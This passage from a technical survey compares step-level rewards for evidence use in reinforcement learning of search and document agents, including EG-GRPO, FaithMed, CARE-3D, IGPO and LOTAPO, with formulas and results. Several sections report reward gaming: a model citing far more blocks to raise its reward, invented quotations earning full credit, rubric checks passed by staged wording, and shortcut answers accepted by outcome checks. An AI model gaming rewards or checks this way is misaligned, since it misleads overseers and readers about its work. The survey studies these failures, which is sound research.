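*EG-GRPO* (Evidence-Guided GRPO; Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own reward. It starts from a list of claims left over from generating each training question. One question asks for the journal that published a writer's research on African literature, and identifies the writer through a concert tour and a film about a US president. Its seven claims include that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012, that *Lincoln* came out in 2012, and that Ken Walibora published in *Research in African Literatures*.

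After a rollout in EG-GRPO, a judge model receives the claims and the numbered results of all searches and page visits. For each claim, the judge picks the earliest result that explicitly states the fact, and EG-GRPO credits the turn that produced it. The judge ignores the model's own inferences. EG-GRPO rewards finding evidence even if the final answer doesn't cite the page, whereas STAMP and CaRR reward only evidence that the model goes on to cite.

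If a question has $K$ claims and turn $t$ of rollout $i$ finds a set $\Delta_{i,t}$ of new ones, the step reward and the discounted return are

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{|\Delta_{i,t}|}{K}, \qquad G_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_{i,k}$$

The return adds up the rewards from the current turn to the last turn $T$, multiplying each reward by $\gamma = 0.95$ for every turn of delay. An early search therefore gets some credit for the discoveries that follow it.

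Suppose a question has five claims, so each is worth 0.2. A rollout makes three searches and then answers without finding claims 4 and 5.

| Turn | Claims known before | Claims in the results | Step reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | none | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Turn 3 earns nothing for claim 1, which the model had already found. The return for turn 1 is 0.4 + 0.95² × 0.2 = 0.58.

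A return of 0.2 would be poor for a first search, with five claims still to find, but it is the maximum when only one remains. EG-GRPO therefore compares each step, where possible, with steps on the same question that started from the same set of known claims. Rollouts often find claims in different orders, so there may be too few such steps. EG-GRPO then uses steps that started with the same number of known claims or, if those are also too few, all steps on the question. It subtracts the group's mean return from each step's return and divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does for whole rollouts.

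In the example, suppose two other rollouts also reach a point where they have found only claims 1 and 2. The next search in one finds the three remaining claims, for a return of 0.6, and the next search in the other finds nothing more, for a return of 0. If four steps are enough for a group, the returns are 0.19, 0.20, 0.60 and 0. Their mean is about 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.22, so the step advantages are −0.26, −0.22, +1.61 and −1.13.

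The final advantage adds a share of this to the ordinary advantage for the rollout's outcome:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{rollout}} + w \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}, -5, 5\right)$$

Luo and colleagues set $w$ to 0.5. If the rollout in the table ends in a correct answer and has a rollout advantage of +1, turns 2 and 3 have advantages of 0.87 and 0.89. Turn 2 gets nearly as much as turn 3 even though it found nothing, because its return includes 95% of the next turn's reward. That is fair if the failed search helped the model write a better query, but it makes the credit much less precise than the step rewards.

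EG-GRPO differs more clearly from STAMP when a rollout fails. If the search that found three claims at once belongs to a rollout with an advantage of −1, the search's final advantage is −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. STAMP could not raise it above −0.90. A step advantage above 2 would make the total positive, so EG-GRPO can reinforce a good search in a failed rollout while still penalizing the wrong answer at the end. EG-GRPO also keeps a training signal when all rollouts on a question succeed or all fail, whereas STAMP has nothing to adjust because the rollout advantage is zero. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of retrieval credit, supports this design. It found that credit works best when it stays with the search that produced the evidence and adds to the outcome reward both when outcomes differ and when they tie.

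### Results for EG-GRPO

Luo and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 2,316 generated questions and ran C-GRPO and STAMP in the same set-up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 4-billion-parameter model. The two xbench rows give results for different editions of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | GRPO | C-GRPO | STAMP | EG-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
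| BrowseComp-ZH | 16.7 | 20.1 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| GAIA | 34.8 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| xbench-DS 2505 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| xbench-DS 2510 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

EG-GRPO gains 5.0 points over GRPO on average, but nearly half of the total comes from GAIA. GAIA is small enough that Zhang and colleagues averaged its scores over three runs, so the 11-point gain is less certain than it looks. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the GAIA score rose from 42.7% to 49.1% and the average gain was 3.6 points. With that model, STAMP scored slightly higher than EG-GRPO on one edition of xbench-DS, 21.1% to 20.8%. STAMP's gains over GRPO were smaller than in Xu and colleagues' experiments with the same base model, at 1.7 points on BrowseComp-ZH instead of 5.5.

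The weight $w$ on the step advantage strongly affects the scores. On GAIA, the smaller model scored 34.7% with $w = 0$, 42.4% with 0.25, 45.9% with 0.5, 41.0% with 0.75 and 37.2% with 1.0. A weight of 0.5 was also best or tied for best on the other four benchmarks. Even with a weight of 1.0, every score was higher than without step credit. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much weight on gathering evidence interferes with putting together the final answer.

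The evidence for comparing steps with equal knowledge is weaker. When Luo and colleagues instead compared each step with all others on the same question, the GAIA score was 47.1%, higher than with the full method. The average over the five benchmarks fell only from 32.3% to 31.6%, mostly because of BrowseComp-ZH. Comparing only steps with exactly the same claims, with no fallback, gave an average of 30.1%. Most of the improvement over GRPO's 27.3% therefore seems to come from having step rewards at all.

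Even with better grouping, the claim list would describe only one route to the answer, because it is drawn from the way the question was generated. EG-GRPO gives no step reward for evidence along another route. In a sample of 320 training questions, correct rollouts found a median of only 42% of the claims, against 26% for incorrect ones. Coverage is correlated with success, but a model can often reach the answer without most of the supposedly required evidence. For example, someone who already knows that Walibora wrote about polyphony doesn't need to look up the concert tour.

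### FaithMed: different criteria for different kinds of steps

Medical exam questions rarely come with a list of the facts that a model should find. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore reward how a model handles evidence. They worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria based on the stages of evidence-based medicine, then had a judge model apply them to 300 sample rollouts. They merged criteria that overlapped, dropped those that nearly every rollout passed or failed, and reworded those that seldom applied. After a medical expert's review, 15 criteria remained, three for each stage.

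| When the criteria apply | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Ask | Does the model pick out the patient details that decide the answer? |
| Search | Acquire | Does the query target a specific gap in the model's knowledge? |
| Step after a search returns results | Appraise | Do the cited passages support the claims attached to them? |
| Step after a search returns results | Apply | Does the model check that the evidence fits this patient? |
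| Final answer | Assess | Does the model admit uncertainty where the evidence is weak? |

A step can fall into several rows. For instance, a second search must meet the criteria both for searching and for using the earlier results.

Some criteria are much easier than others, so FaithMed subtracts from each score the average among comparable steps. If $J_{k,m}$ is 1 when step $k$ meets criterion $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_{k,m}$ is that average, the step reward is

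$$r_k = \sum_{m} \left(J_{k,m} - \mu_{k,m}\right)$$

Suppose a search meets two criteria that 90% and 50% of comparable steps meet, and fails one that 20% meet. If the terms are summed, its reward is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, mostly from the harder of the two criteria it met. The paper also describes the combination as a mean. FaithMed then normalizes rewards across steps that work on the same question and follow similar search results, and adds 0.05 times the normalized reward to the rollout's outcome advantage.

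Zhang and colleagues tested two small models on seven medical benchmarks. They also tried a version that pooled the rubric scores over the whole rollout. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model and preparation | Outcome reward only | Pooled rubric reward added | Step rubric reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
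| 1.7 billion, after supervised training | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| 4 billion, after supervised training | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

Pooled and step rewards use the same criteria, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence here that it matters which step gets the credit. Pooling gave almost no benefit, and after supervised training it did harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that with pooled scores, an early search gets credit or blame for how the model later judges passages and writes its answer. After supervised training, however, step rewards beat outcome rewards by only 1.1 and 2.1 points, which suggests that good examples can teach some of the same behavior.

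The trained models also did better on the criteria. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2 to 53.9, and its score for applying it from 23.3 to 41.4. On a question about the criteria for a severe inflammatory response, for example, it searched for the exact temperature, heart-rate and blood-count thresholds, while the untrained model looked up the symptoms and treatment of the underlying infection. But many of the scoring criteria test for a particular kind of sentence. A model can pass the check for premature conclusions by writing down a wrong first guess and then correcting it, whether or not it ever favored that guess, so higher scores on such criteria don't prove that the reasoning is more faithful.

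### Quote-and-retrieve: locating evidence from text

A document model usually has all the pages from the start, so there is no search log of when it found something. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* at least makes it easier to see what the model is citing. The model writes an answer and a list of word-for-word quotations. Separately, a layout parser divides the document into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and figures, with a median of 388 blocks per document. A retriever compares every quotation with an image of every block, then matches each quotation to its own block so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The positions of the matched blocks become the citations.

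This method also shows that much apparent attribution failure comes from asking models for coordinates. Six open models answered the same 719 questions from *CiteVQA* twice, citing evidence once with box coordinates and once with quotations. With coordinates, no model found more than 8.1% of the necessary evidence at an IoU of 0.5. With quotations, the models found between 25.9% and 46.9%, and the share of good answers without acceptable evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. When asked for coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B cited the right page for 30.7% of the evidence but the right box for only 0.3%.

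The parser and retriever help with the quotations, so the researchers checked how much of the improvement was due to them. Moving each coordinate box to the best-matching block on its page raised the figures only to between 5.0% and 23.5%. Searching with the question alone found between 22.7% and 29.1%. Adding the model's answer to the search raised this to between 32.5% and 42.8%, and for three of the six models this worked better than their quotations. The quotations are therefore not clear proof that a model knew where its evidence was, because for those three models a retriever could do as well by looking for text that resembles the answer.

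Models can learn to locate evidence by coordinates. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview found 68.9% of the evidence that way in *CiteVQA*'s own test, and LAT's training greatly improved its boxes. But a low score for boxes can reflect trouble with the coordinate format or a poor choice of evidence, and a reward based on IoU penalizes both in the same way.

Training used 1,584 questions with reference answers and no labeled regions. The reward multiplies a judge model's scores for the answer and for the cited blocks. The rise in strict attributed accuracy from 22.4 to 33.8 comes from a single training run.

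Most of the gain came from citing more. Citations per answer rose from 2.1 to 4.6, while the share that hit annotated evidence fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers kept only as many citations as the untrained model had given, the trained model found about 31% of the necessary evidence, compared with the untrained model's 39.9%. Some of the extra citations were still useful. On questions where the trained model cited more, a separate judge's relevance score rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100. Because the judge used for the reward scores all the blocks together, the reward does little to help the policy tell good citations from bad ones.

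### Labels, judge calls and judge errors

All five methods need a reference answer for each question. They differ in what else they need and in how finely they assign credit for evidence.

| Method | Other labels | Judge calls per rollout | Where the evidence credit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRR | Checklist, written by a model from the question | 3 | Whole rollout |
| STAMP | Hidden entities and relations | 3 | Action that first exposed the page |
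| EG-GRPO | List of claims | 2 | Turn that found the claim, and earlier turns at a discount |
| FaithMed | 15 criteria shared by all questions | 1 for each step | Step that met the criteria |
| Quote-and-retrieve | None | 1 | Whole rollout |

The counts for the three web-search methods include a call to grade the answer. With eight rollouts per question and two passes through the data, EG-GRPO's training involves about 37,000 rollouts and 74,000 judge calls. FaithMed needs more judge calls for longer rollouts, although a single call covers all the criteria for a step.

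Human checks found the judges fairly accurate. CaRR's judge agreed with people on 95.1% of decisions about whether cited pages supported a statement, and STAMP's agreed on 97.3% of decisions about relations. EG-GRPO's judge was right 91.0% of the time about whether the results supported a claim, but Luo and colleagues checked only 67 claims. At that rate, if errors are independent, the judge would make at least one error in 38% of rollouts on a five-claim question.

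In EG-GRPO, one error by the judge can affect several steps. If the judge misses claim 2 in the first turn of the earlier example, that turn's reward drops from 0.4 to 0.2. EG-GRPO then compares the next two turns with steps that started from claim 1 alone. If claim 2 appears again in turn 3, the judge may credit it there and reward the wrong search.

If CaRR's judge wrongly rejects the only statement that links the answer to the rest of the evidence, every other statement loses its connection to the answer and the rubric reward falls to zero. This removes at most 0.3 of the total reward, and only from correct rollouts. STAMP limits the effect of an error to a tenth of a step's advantage, but a poor judge can still do harm. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with a search for matching names and keywords, accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 15.6%, below the 18.9% of GRPO with no step credit.

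In quote-and-retrieve, the judge can assess the evidence correctly and still reward a bad quotation. The retriever returns a block for every quotation, even an invented one, and the judge sees only the block, so an invented quotation gets the full reward if its block contains the right evidence. After training, only 50.6% of the model's quotations closely matched the text of any block in the document, compared with 48.7% before.

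## How can a reward tell whether the evidence changed the answer?

A model can answer from memory even when the source it cites resembles its claim and a judge model agrees that the source supports it. *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about scanned rooms after asking a separate tool for evidence, such as a picture of an object. Asked where a pillow was, the model said it was on a bed, and it gave the same answer when the researchers replaced the picture with a fixed placeholder. The answer was right in one room, but in another the pillow was on a sofa. Of the 317 errors the model made on MSQA, a benchmark of such questions, 103 stayed the same when the researchers masked the evidence.

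The same masking can supply a reward during training, based on how far the correct answer's probability falls when the evidence is hidden.

### Scoring the answer with and without the evidence

In CARE-3D, the model receives a question $x$ and writes a request $a$, which consists of a short search phrase and a choice of one of four tools. The tools return, respectively, a ranked list of matching objects, the objects' coordinates and sizes, their direction and distance from the observer, and a picture. The model then reads the returned evidence $e$, writes its reasoning and gives an answer.

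The reward is called CARE, for Counterfactual Attribution of Returned Evidence. The scorer takes the known correct answer $y^*$, which has $L$ tokens, and reads off how probable the model finds it in two contexts. One contains the evidence and the other contains a placeholder $m(e)$. The Evidence Gain of rollout $i$ is the average difference in log-probability:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y^*_k \mid x, a_i, e_i) - \log \pi(y^*_k \mid x, a_i, m(e_i))\Big]$$

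Both contexts leave out the reasoning the model wrote in the rollout. That reasoning came after the model saw the evidence, so it may contain a sentence like "the pillow is on the sofa". If that sentence stayed in the masked context, the model could read the answer there, and the evidence would seem to add nothing. The model could write new reasoning for each context, but then part of the difference would come from chance variation between the two texts.

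Evidence Gains vary with the difficulty of the question, so CARE standardizes them within the group of rollouts and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 (the full formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero):

$$z_i = \frac{\mathrm{EG}_i - \mu_{\mathrm{EG}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{EG}}}, \qquad r_i^{\mathrm{CARE}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is the single token "sofa", and the model gives it a probability of 0.20 when the evidence is masked. The model makes different requests in four rollouts.

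| Returned evidence | Probability of "sofa" | Evidence Gain | $z$ | CARE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the pillow on the sofa | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Coordinates of the pillow and the furniture | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Ranked list of objects | 0.20 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.39 |
| Picture of the bed | 0.10 | −0.69 | −1.34 | 0.21 |

The total reward is the sum of the answer reward, the format reward and 0.2 times the CARE reward. A judge model grades answers from 1 to 5, and each extra point adds 0.2 to the total in the first 200 training steps and 0.3 after that. The weighted CARE rewards of two rollouts always differ by less than 0.2, so good evidence can't outweigh a better answer, and CARE mainly separates rollouts whose answers are equally good.

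As in GRPO, standardizing the gains removes their scale, so on a question where the evidence hardly matters, the CARE reward may be ranking gains that differ only by noise.

### Results for CARE-3D

Hu and colleagues combined CARE with a second change, Group Coverage Sampling. Six of the eight rollouts in a group choose their own tools, and the other two must use the tools those six chose least. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on a 100-point scale. The last column counts an object in Beacon3D, a second benchmark, only if the model answers every question about that object correctly.

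| Training | MSQA | Beacon3D, single questions | Beacon3D, whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.1 | 59.6 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on answer and format | 62.6 | 61.6 | 22.9 |
| Same, with CARE | 63.2 | 62.6 | 25.4 |
| Same, with coverage sampling | 64.7 | 62.4 | 23.7 |
| Same, with both | 65.7 | 64.5 | 25.7 |

CARE by itself adds only 0.6 points on MSQA, and it lowers the score from 76.0 to 71.9 on questions about whether something exists. Its benefit is clearer for whole objects, where lucky guesses help less.

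The choice of comparison matters far more. When Hu and colleagues compared the evidence with random tokens instead of a placeholder, the full method's score for whole objects fell from 25.7 to 13.9. When they compared it with the output of a different tool, the MSQA score fell to 21.2, far below the supervised model's. Comparing two useful tools may make each seem unhelpful, although such a steep fall suggests that training broke down altogether.

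A more direct test edited the evidence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignores the evidence would keep its old answer and be wrong. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4%, while CARE-3D's fell only from 56.8% to 55.9%. CARE-3D also corrected 47 of the 103 errors that masking had left unchanged. This is good evidence that the trained model uses what the tools return. But both tests compare it with the supervised model, not with one trained on answers and format alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to CARE.

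### Information gain after each search

CARE-3D makes one request per question, but a search agent may make ten. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), reward each turn for how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer $a$:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{IG}} = \log \pi(a \mid q, o_{\le t}) - \log \pi(a \mid q, o_{\le t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is everything in the rollout up to turn $t$, and the log-probability is again averaged over the answer's tokens. If the probability is 0.05 before the first search and 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80 after the first, second and third, the gains are 0, 2.08 and 0.69.

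IGPO normalizes the gains and the outcome rewards separately within the group, then gives each turn the undiscounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. Before normalization, the three gains above give the first search a total of 2.77, the second 2.77 and the third 0.69. As in EG-GRPO, a search that found nothing gets credit for the next one, but in IGPO it gets full credit because there is no discount.

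Wang and colleagues append one copy of the correct answer for each turn and restrict what each copy can attend to, so the model scores all the turns in a single pass. The scoring adds less than 0.02% to the time for a training step.

They tested IGPO on seven question-answering datasets, using a score for word overlap with the reference answer (F1). The table shows the averages.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
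|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Wang and colleagues say the smaller model improved more because small models more often produce groups in which every rollout gets the same outcome reward. If so, almost any step reward that varies between rollouts might help. *CIGPO* (2026), which describes a similar method, also suggests that information gain may matter less than this variation. In its GRPO run on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, every group eventually had zero advantage and training stopped.

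An independent comparison was much less favorable to IGPO. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, reimplemented several methods in one code base and tested them with five combinations of model and tool-call format. An outcome-only reward beat IGPO in four of them. With Qwen3-8B, the two scores were as close as 49.5% and 49.1% correct. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had no instruction training, IGPO got 29.7% and the outcome-only reward 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues think the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to guide its training. The set-ups also differed. Wang and colleagues used Google and allowed up to ten turns, while Zhao and colleagues used a local copy of Wikipedia and allowed up to four searches.

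*TIPS* takes the probabilities from a teacher model instead of the policy being trained. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it improved average exact match by 11.8% relative to Proximal Policy Optimization.

Another argument for information gain is that successful rollouts accumulate much more of it than failed ones, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total gain is the rise in the correct answer's probability from start to finish. A rollout with a high total will therefore usually end in the correct answer, whichever searches deserve the credit. Zhang and colleagues use the gain mainly to decide which unfinished rollouts to continue, and as a reward only for rollouts that stop because no branch is left to extend. They report average accuracy improvements of 2.9% and 1.8% over the best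 competing method for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

### PDCR: perception and reasoning steps

A model that answers questions about an image has its evidence from the start, so its steps are pieces of its own reasoning. Some describe the image ("the person is standing at a counter"), and others draw conclusions from earlier steps. *PDCR* (Perception-Decomposed Confidence Reward; Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from each step as IGPO does for each turn, but scores the two kinds of step separately.

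To tell them apart, Yoon and colleagues compare the probability of the step $h_k$ given the real image $I$ with its probability given a white one:

$$V_k = \log \pi(h_k \mid I, q, h_{<k}) - \log \pi(h_k \mid I_{\text{white}}, q, h_{<k})$$

A description of the image gets a high score because the model would be unlikely to write it without seeing the image. PDCR then uses Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, to find the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. The resulting classification matched labels from a GPT model for 76.2% of steps, compared with at most 67.5% when a fixed share of steps was always treated as perception.

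For each step, PDCR adds the current gain to the discounted later gains, then rescales these sums to run from 0 to 1, separately for perception and reasoning steps. Suppose the sums for perception steps run from 0.2 to 0.6 and those for reasoning steps from −1 to 3. If PDCR rescaled them all together, every perception step would land between 0.30 and 0.40, and the reward would hardly distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. Reasoning steps tend to dominate a shared scale because they make up 69% of all steps.

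The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| DAPO (resamples until a group has mixed outcomes) | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| PACR (same gains, all steps rescaled together) | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| PDCR with steps split at random | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| PDCR | 45.2 | 52.9 |

DAPO is an important comparison because it handles groups of equal outcomes without step rewards. PDCR beats it by about a point, which suggests that information gain does more than add variation. The random split suggests that sorting the steps correctly also helps. However, these differences are small and need to be confirmed with repeated training runs. PDCR also takes more than 1.5 times as much computation per training step as GRPO.

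PDCR uses the white image only to sort steps. Dependence on the image would be a poor reward by itself, because an inaccurate description may depend on the image as strongly as an accurate one.

### Redundant, combined and already known evidence

IGPO scores a search when it happens. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, wait until the rollout has finished its searches, replace one search and its results with a placeholder, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls:

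$$\Delta_t = S(a \mid c_{\text{full}}) - S(a \mid c_{\setminus t})$$

$S$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $c_{\text{full}}$ contains all the searches, and $c_{\setminus t}$ contains all but search $t$. The two methods can disagree sharply. In the table, a rollout makes search A and then search B, and the middle columns show the probability of the correct answer given different search results.

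| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Gain when added (A, B) | Loss when removed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the same fact | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.08, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The facts help only together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0, 2.08 | 2.08, 2.08 |
| The model knows the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If two searches find the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so LOTAPO scores both as useless. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't model interactions between several removed turns. IGPO credits whichever search came first. Averaging each search's gain over every possible order (the Shapley value) would give each 1.04, but it requires a score for every combination of searches, and ten searches have 1,024 combinations.

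Refusing to pay for repetition is sometimes the aim. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, want shorter solutions to math problems, so they pay a step only if it raises the log-probability $\ell_k$ above its best earlier level:

$$\Delta_k = \max\!\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then recovers, the recovery is not rewarded. For attribution, though, a second source that independently confirms a figure can be useful to the reader, and this formula rewards it only if it makes the model more confident than before. A plain information gain reward also doesn't reliably prevent redundant retrieval. Zhao and colleagues found that 40% of what their IGPO-trained model retrieved overlapped with its earlier results, compared with 4% for the model trained on outcomes. The untrained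 model had an overlap of 36% when it continued from the same search histories as the IGPO model.

Zhu and colleagues designed LOTAPO for cases where evidence must be combined. To find where a film's director was born, an agent may first have to look up who the director is. The name alone gives little information about the birthplace, so the first search receives almost no reward when it happens. IGPO partly makes up for this by passing later gains back to earlier turns, but it would give a pointless first search the same share. LOTAPO distinguishes the two because removing a pointless search does no harm.

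LOTAPO can underrate the first search because, when it removes that search, it keeps the text of the second, whose query probably includes the director's name. The model can then still connect the second page to the question. CARE-3D avoids this problem by leaving out all the reasoning, which is easy with only one request.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, switching from IGPO's score to LOTAPO's backward score raised average exact match from 27.3% to 28.5%. Results improved on three datasets of multi-step questions but fell from 25.2% to 20.0% on a fourth, Bamboogle. Adding a filter to LOTAPO raised the average to 32.6%. The filter discards a turn's normalized score if its sign differs from the raw score's, as when a search lowers the answer's probability but by less than the others in its group. The same filter raised IGPO's average only to 28.2%, so the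 filter and the backward score seem to work best together.

Prior knowledge limits every score of this kind. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, perfect evidence can raise the log-probability by only 0.105. This happens often. Zhao and colleagues found that the search corpus lacked the necessary documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, yet the model trained on outcomes answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once. A gain near zero is accurate in such cases, because the evidence did not change the answer. But a reader still needs a good citation, and the reward gives the model little reason to find one. CARE and IGPO may even reward noise on these questions, since both rescale the gains within each group.

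### Effect, support and faithful reasoning

A positive Evidence Gain means that the evidence made the correct answer more probable for one model in one context, but the evidence may still not support the answer. A list of furniture that mentions a sofa could make "sofa" more probable by introducing the word, without showing where the pillow is. The gain can also be low when a source fully supports the answer, because the model misreads the source or the reference answer uses unusual wording. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the wording problem, and that a context with a placeholder may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

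A gain also need not change the model's answer. Because the formulas use logarithms, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.004 earns the same reward as raising it from 0.2 to 0.8, although the model would almost certainly still answer wrongly in the first case.

All these methods also need a known correct answer. *InfoPO* removes this requirement by rewarding turns whose results change the probabilities of the agent's next actions. This reward doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, and a misleading page can change those probabilities as much as a useful one.

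The score also doesn't establish that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. CARE doesn't take the reasoning into account, so a rollout can have a high Evidence Gain even if its explanation refers to the wrong object. IGPO and PDCR include the model's text, which can make it unclear whether the evidence or the text raised the score. If the model recalls the correct answer and writes it down during a search turn, the answer's probability rises regardless of what the search returns.

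## Do step rewards work better than rewarding only the final result?

An outcome reward takes little compute and is fairly hard to game, because a program only has to compare the answer with a reference. But it provides no training signal when every rollout in a group gets the same result, and it rewards a correct answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. A step reward can give rollouts with the same result different scores, but it depends on a scorer that makes mistakes.

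Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, estimated how often an answer check accepts poor reasoning. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from leading models came from shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. However, their strict definition of a shortcut can include valid methods. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested numbers near 200,162 and multiplied the primes it found until the result matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, although the match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorization.

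DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and decided against them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to check whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labeling didn't scale. They also expected a learned reward model to lead to reward hacking and to need retraining. They considered such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but thought the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

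Some of these objections have since weakened for grounded reasoning. A search or a page visit is a clearly defined step, and the judges in CaRR, STAMP and EG-GRPO agreed with people on 91% to 97% of the sampled decisions about evidence. In formal mathematics, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes its step signals from the proof checker Lean, so it doesn't need a fallible judge. Judging informal reasoning is still difficult. Ren and colleagues' automatic detector agreed with experts on 75% of solutions and caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had marked.

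Outcome rewards may also provide more information about individual steps than they appear to. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that, under mild assumptions, GRPO already behaves as if it had a step reward estimated from its own rollouts. If two rollouts begin with the same search, then one succeeds and the other fails, with advantages of +1 and −1, their updates cancel on the shared tokens and only affect the tokens after the split. This only works when rollouts share an opening, but it means a separate step reward has to add something to the comparison GRPO already makes.

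### LAT without some of its rewards

Liu and colleagues retrained LAT without the step reward, keeping the rewards for the answer, the final box and the format. They also trained a version that dropped the accuracy and grounding rewards but kept the outcome gate on the step reward. The table gives averages over the four tests (one page and three pages, each from Wiki-VISA and Paper-VISA).

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Correct final boxes (%) | Step score |
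|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 54.4 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| All rewards | 58.7 | 47.1 | 54.6 |
| No step reward | 57.2 | 43.8 | 39.1 |
| No accuracy or grounding reward, gate kept | 56.8 | 33.1 | 56.5 |

Removing the step reward lowers answer accuracy by about 1.5 points, box accuracy by 3.3 and the step score by 15.5. The drops in answer and box accuracy are small, but they appear in all four tests, so they are probably not due to chance. Still, reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement in box accuracy even without the step reward, raising it by 14.6 points, compared with 17.9 when the step reward is included.

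The grounding reward probably caused most of the gain in box accuracy, since it rewards exactly what the box test measures. When Liu and colleagues removed it together with the accuracy reward, box accuracy was only 4 points above the supervised stage. Answer accuracy held up much better, because the gate still makes up to one point of reward depend on an accurate answer. Removing the gate as well did serious damage. The gated step reward is therefore partly an outcome reward, and this test doesn't show that step rewards can replace checks on the answer.

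The 15.5-point difference in the step score is the weakest evidence for the step reward, because Liu and colleagues calculate the score with the same retriever and threshold as the reward.

In LAT's own results, a higher step score did not always come with better grounding. On single pages from Paper-VISA, dropping the accuracy and grounding rewards raised the step score from 35.5 to 44.2 but lowered the share of correct final boxes from 49.9% to 28.7%. Among untrained models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B placed more final boxes correctly than the 7-billion-parameter version in three of the four tests, but its step scores were all below 1, while the smaller model's were between 12.4 and 29.5.

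There is also no version of LAT trained on answers alone. The version without the step reward is still rewarded for the correct final box, so the experiment compares rewarding evidence at every step with rewarding it only at the end. Rewarding every step adds about 3 points of box accuracy.

### ReasonRAG: preferences between steps

Research on search agents includes more direct comparisons, although most of it measures only answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, trained an agent called ReasonRAG, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, explore a tree of possible searches, evidence extracts and answers for each question. To score a partial rollout, they completed it $k$ times and averaged the results:

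$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

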